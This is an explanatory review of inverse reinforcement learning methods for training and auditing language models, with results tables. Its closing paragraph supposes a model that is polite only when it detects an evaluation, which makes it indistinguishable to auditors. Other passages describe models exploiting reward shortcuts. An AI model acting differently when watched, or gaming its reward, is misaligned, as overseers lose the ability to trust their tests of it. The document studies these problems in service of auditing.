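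R-AIRL beat fine-tuning in seven of the nine settings, but only the gains on GSM8K clearly exceed the uncertainty of about two points in each figure. Scoring every token was less stable. With per-token scoring, Qwen2.5-7B reached only 38.4 per cent on GSM8K, and in some runs the learned reward kept rising while accuracy did not.

Much of the success depends on comparing final answers. GSM8K's recorded answers are almost always correct, so matching the expert's answer is nearly equivalent to passing the checker. In a test with a smaller Qwen model, accuracy on GSM8K was 31 per cent when the critic was trained only to distinguish the expert's text from the model's, and 56 per cent when the researchers sorted the model's attempts by their final answers. Sorting also raised the correlation between reward and correctness from 0.18 to 0.47. Adding corrupted solutions raised it further to 0.54 and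 lowered the correlation between reward and format from 0.28 to 0.11. The precautions against style worked because they added information about what the critic should reward, whereas from the demonstrations alone it had learned mostly about features other than correctness.

After training, the reward can still help to choose among a model's answers. When a model wrote 16 answers to each question, picking the one with the highest reward beat picking at random in 26 of 27 settings. The largest gain, 17.4 points, was for the model that had collapsed to 38.4 per cent, while the best Qwen2.5-7B model on GSM8K improved by 3 points. Critics trained with other models, and often on other benchmarks, also helped to choose among answers from a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B in all 18 combinations tried. That model had never trained against these critics, so at least some of what they learned applies beyond the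 model each was trained with.

Fanconi and colleagues also used the reward to find errors. They inserted one mistake into a correct GSM8K solution and looked for the sharpest fall in reward. In the best case, the fall came within seven tokens of the mistake 86.1 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent by chance. Demonstrations don't determine how reward divides among tokens, so this ability must come from elsewhere, probably from the corrupted solutions used in training. Those contained the same kinds of mistake as the test, changed operators and changed numbers. It is less certain how well the critic locates other kinds.

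R-AIRL produces a reusable estimate of whether reasoning is sound and likely to reach the expert's answer. The researchers built that criterion into the examples, so the estimate's usefulness doesn't show that they recovered an objective from the expert's behaviour.

### RARO

Most recorded answers come without the reasoning behind them. Fine-tuning on the answers alone doesn't teach a model to reason first, because the probability of an answer is a sum over every line of reasoning that could lead to it, and that sum is impractical to compute. Cai and colleagues avoid computing this sum by using reinforcement learning in their method, RARO, which lets the model write any reasoning and rewards only the answer.

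The first critic looked at one answer and guessed whether it came from the expert or the model. As the model improved, the guesses became random and the reward became uninformative, as happens in GAIL. The final version shows the critic both answers to the same question and asks it to pick the expert's or declare a tie. The critic earns 1 for picking correctly and a smaller amount for a tie. If a tie earns 0.55, the critic does best to declare one whenever its chance of picking correctly is below 55 per cent. The model earns 1 when the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's and a partial reward for a tie. The reward for two equally good answers therefore no longer depends on a random guess.

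A single language model both writes answers and acts as the critic that compares them. Half of the critic's comparisons use answers from earlier in training, because without these the model cycled through a fixed set of tricks that the critic kept forgetting.

The table compares RARO with other methods on three tasks. In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals 24, and DeepMath contains harder maths problems. For poetry, the figure is how often GPT-5 chose the model's poem over the expert's. The Countdown model had 1.5 billion parameters, and the others had 7 billion.

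| Task | Supervised fine-tuning | Best other method without a checker | RARO | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, accuracy | 40.7% | 40.4% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, accuracy | 42.3% | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, preferred to the expert's | 5.9% | 5.1% | 25.0% | None exists |

The Countdown model learned to propose combinations, check them and backtrack, although no demonstration showed these steps. Giving it twice as many reasoning tokens as in training raised its accuracy to 61.3 per cent. In a test on DeepMath with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing the tie option lowered accuracy from 41.3 to 38.6 per cent, and removing the old answers lowered it to 35.4 per cent.

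During training, the critic always has an expert answer to the same question beside the model's, so in maths it can often do well just by checking whether the two agree. But it also learned to judge answers without an expert's for comparison. When it chose among 16 of the small model's answers to each DeepMath problem by knockout tournament, with no expert answer available, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 53.6 per cent.

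Even so, RARO gives little reason to think the critic's preferences match the expert's. Cai and colleagues report that the critic may prefer very different answers at different points in training, and that they could not extract a compact, stable standard from its explanations. In poetry, the critic's and the model's rewards both oscillated. An expert's objective should not change between training steps, so RARO is better described as a training signal that adapts to the model's current weaknesses.

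### Reinforced Adversarial Learning

Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL), the method in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026), uses a separate critic, called a judge, which can be much larger than the model being trained. The judge takes a question and one answer, without the reasoning, and outputs the probability that the answer comes from the reference set. That probability is the model's only reward. The judge keeps training on the model's new answers, but it skips updates while it can too easily tell them from reference answers, so that the model still has something to learn from.

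The judge could learn to reward only superficial features, but Bou and colleagues expect it to go beyond them as it and the model train against each other. The formula for whole answers shows why it might. A judge that separates expert answers from the current model's answers is estimating the ratio of an answer's probabilities under the two. Once the model uses the expert's layout as often as the expert does, layout no longer affects this ratio, and the judge can separate the answers only by some other difference. The judge's scores therefore always depend on the current model.

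The researchers had an exact checker for three tasks but used it only to measure the results. The tasks were multiplying two four-digit numbers; solving Countdown-Code, a version of Countdown in which the model edits a Python file; and working out a molecule's formula from SMILES, a notation that writes its structure as a line of text. The table gives scores out of 100, with the size of the judge in brackets. A readable Countdown-Code solution that fails scores 20.

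| Task | Supervised fine-tuning | Checker | RAL, judge as large as the model | RAL, larger judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.5 | 93.8 | 86.1 (0.6B) | 94.9 (4B) |
| Countdown-Code | 44.9 | 85.8 | 71.8 (1.7B) | 87.8 (32B) |
| Molecular formula | 94.5 | 67.9 | 77.3 (8B) | 81.6 (32B) |

With the larger judges, RAL matched the checker on multiplication and overtook it on Countdown-Code after 4,000 training steps, though the confidence intervals overlap on both tasks and RAL trained for longer. On molecular formulas, RAL clearly outperformed the checker. The judge tended to give wrong answers more credit when they were nearly right, whereas a checker gives all wrong answers the same score. This partial credit helps most when every attempt at a question fails, because the checker's scores then give the model nothing to learn from.

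The comparison with fine-tuning is less informative than it looks because the fine-tuned models had to answer without reasoning first, while the RAL models could reason at length. Four-digit multiplication is very hard to do in one step, so the gap between 0.5 and 94.9 mostly reflects the value of reasoning. Fine-tuning beat every other method on molecular formulas, where reasoning mattered less.

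The judge also had information beyond the reference answers. Its instructions for multiplication described the references as exact products. For Countdown-Code, the instructions stated the rules of the task in full, and the researchers had used a checker to discard faulty references. The experiments show that a large judge can turn a stated rule and some correct examples into a reward nearly as good as a checker, or better, but not how much of the rule it could have worked out from the examples alone.

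In another experiment, the researchers asked a model for a plausible research abstract without naming a field, and gave a trained judge 5,000 reference abstracts, all biomedical. Neither the model's instructions nor the judge's mentioned biomedicine. By the end of training, nearly all the model's abstracts were biomedical, and they were about as varied as at the start. For comparison, the researchers trained a model against a fixed judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. They told this judge the field and showed it a real abstract alongside each generated one. The model's reward rose steadily, but 125 of its last 128 abstracts were about microplastics and Pacific oysters. The trained judge had inferred the field from the references, and it kept correcting the model when the model found a shortcut.

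The last experiment shows the limits of learning from appearance. The model wrote abstracts for grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health from their titles alone. Specialists who had or were studying for a biomedical PhD saw each one beside the real abstract, and mistook the real one for the generated one 55 per cent of the time. The rate was 44 per cent before training and 37 per cent for the best competing model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The trained abstracts increasingly built their hypotheses on preliminary findings, as real applicants do, but the model had only a title and had to make its findings up. Scientists presumably describe preliminary results to convince reviewers with evidence, but the judge could reward only the description.

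In these experiments, the judge and the model improve together, and Bou and colleagues note that the judge can be discarded afterwards. To show that the judge captures the expert's objective, researchers would have to freeze it and train a new model against it from scratch. Many GAIL and AIRL rewards fail this test.

### Inferring what a model was trained to do

Some researchers apply IRL to the finished model, treating its outputs as demonstrations to infer what reward its developers trained it on. The formula for whole answers suits this problem better than it suits a human expert, because developers commonly train models to maximise a reward minus a KL penalty. If training came close to its optimum, anyone who can read the probability of an answer before and after training can compute its reward from the ratio of the two, up to the temperature and a constant for each prompt. But auditors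 want a rule that people can understand, and this method gives only a number for each answer.

*IR³* (2026) estimates the reward from samples alone. The method mixes one answer from the trained model with several from the original, and adjusts a reward network until the softmax of its scores picks out the trained model's answer. The original model's probabilities and the constant for each prompt cancel in this comparison. *IR³* notes that several rewards can produce the same policy, and its method is meant to find one that explains the change in behaviour.

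In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to recover a language model's reward when the true reward was known. They trained two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. For each model, they then fitted a second reward that scored non-toxic text from the trained model above toxic text from the original. The recovered rewards classified text as toxic or not with 84 and 89 per cent accuracy. Training the smaller model again with its recovered reward cut the toxicity rate from 12.4 to 6.2 per cent, compared with 6.7 per cent for the true reward. The larger model provides weaker evidence because the true reward had lowered its toxicity rate only from 23.7 to 22.2 per cent.

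In the same experiment, Joselowitz and colleagues compared eight rewards with similarly high accuracy, out of 60 from the smaller model's training run. Some gave toxic text large penalties, while others gave non-toxic text large rewards. The researchers regard this variety as a strength because each reward might reflect a different human preference. But the true reward was a single classifier, and no group of people with differing views took part, so the variety shows which aspects of the reward the data did not determine.

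The differences hardly affect the choice between a toxic and a non-toxic reply but, like the errors of scale in the two-room house, they matter when an auditor wants to know how the model would weigh toxicity against something else, such as helpfulness.

Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, try to reduce the ambiguity by focusing on difficult pairs, which the current reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. Their method requires a wider reward margin within these pairs than within the others. They prove that this shrinks the set of rewards that fit, and conclude that it makes the reward less ambiguous.

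The proof is correct for the version that uses margins, but the conclusion is too strong. Suppose a reward separates every pair of answers by at least 1, and the method now requires a margin of 2 on the difficult pairs. Doubling the reward meets the new requirement without changing how it ranks the answers. The stricter margin therefore removes only the scaled-down copies of each reward, and every ranking that was possible before is still possible. A smaller set of rewards also helps only if it still contains the true reward, and the stricter margin could exclude the true reward if it scores some difficult pairs almost equally.

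Their experiments measured how well the learned reward classified examples and how far it was from the true reward, which was again a toxicity classifier. The table gives results for one of the models. F1 combines the share of flagged examples that were correct with the share of relevant examples that were found. The distance is a simple form of STARC.

| Method | Uses toxicity labels to find difficult pairs | F1, higher is better | Distance from true reward, lower is better |
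|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum-margin IRL | – | 0.747 | 0.686 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | – | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Failure-aware, maximum-margin | Yes | 0.749 | 0.669 |
| Failure-aware, maximum-entropy | Yes | 0.757 | 0.628 |
| Failure-aware, maximum-margin | No | 0.770 | 0.850 |
| Failure-aware, maximum-entropy | No | 0.802 | 0.822 |

The versions that worked without labels classified best but were furthest from the true reward, although the paper's text reports that they were closest. The versions that came closest used toxicity labels, which give direct information about the answer and which an auditor wouldn't have without already knowing what to look for. Some of the measured distance may be harmless, because the calculation removes one overall constant rather than a separate one for each prompt. The failure-aware reward was still useful for training. A model trained on it produced toxic text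 about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for an ordinary IRL reward and 4 per cent for the true one.

In both studies, the researchers knew the objective concerned toxicity and chose prompts and tests to match. A reward that also captured another effect of training, such as shorter replies, could have scored just as well. These methods can support a suspicion about a model's objective, but a good score doesn't rule out other objectives that the prompts never triggered.

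It is harder to infer a reward from a model that behaves differently when it detects a test. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that results about identifying rewards usually assume that the expert's policy doesn't depend on how the data are collected. Suppose one model is always polite and another is polite only when it suspects an evaluation. If the second model recognises every test, the two produce the same transcripts, and IRL will infer the same reward for both. More tests of the same kind won't distinguish them, so an auditor would need outputs from situations that the second model takes for ordinary use.
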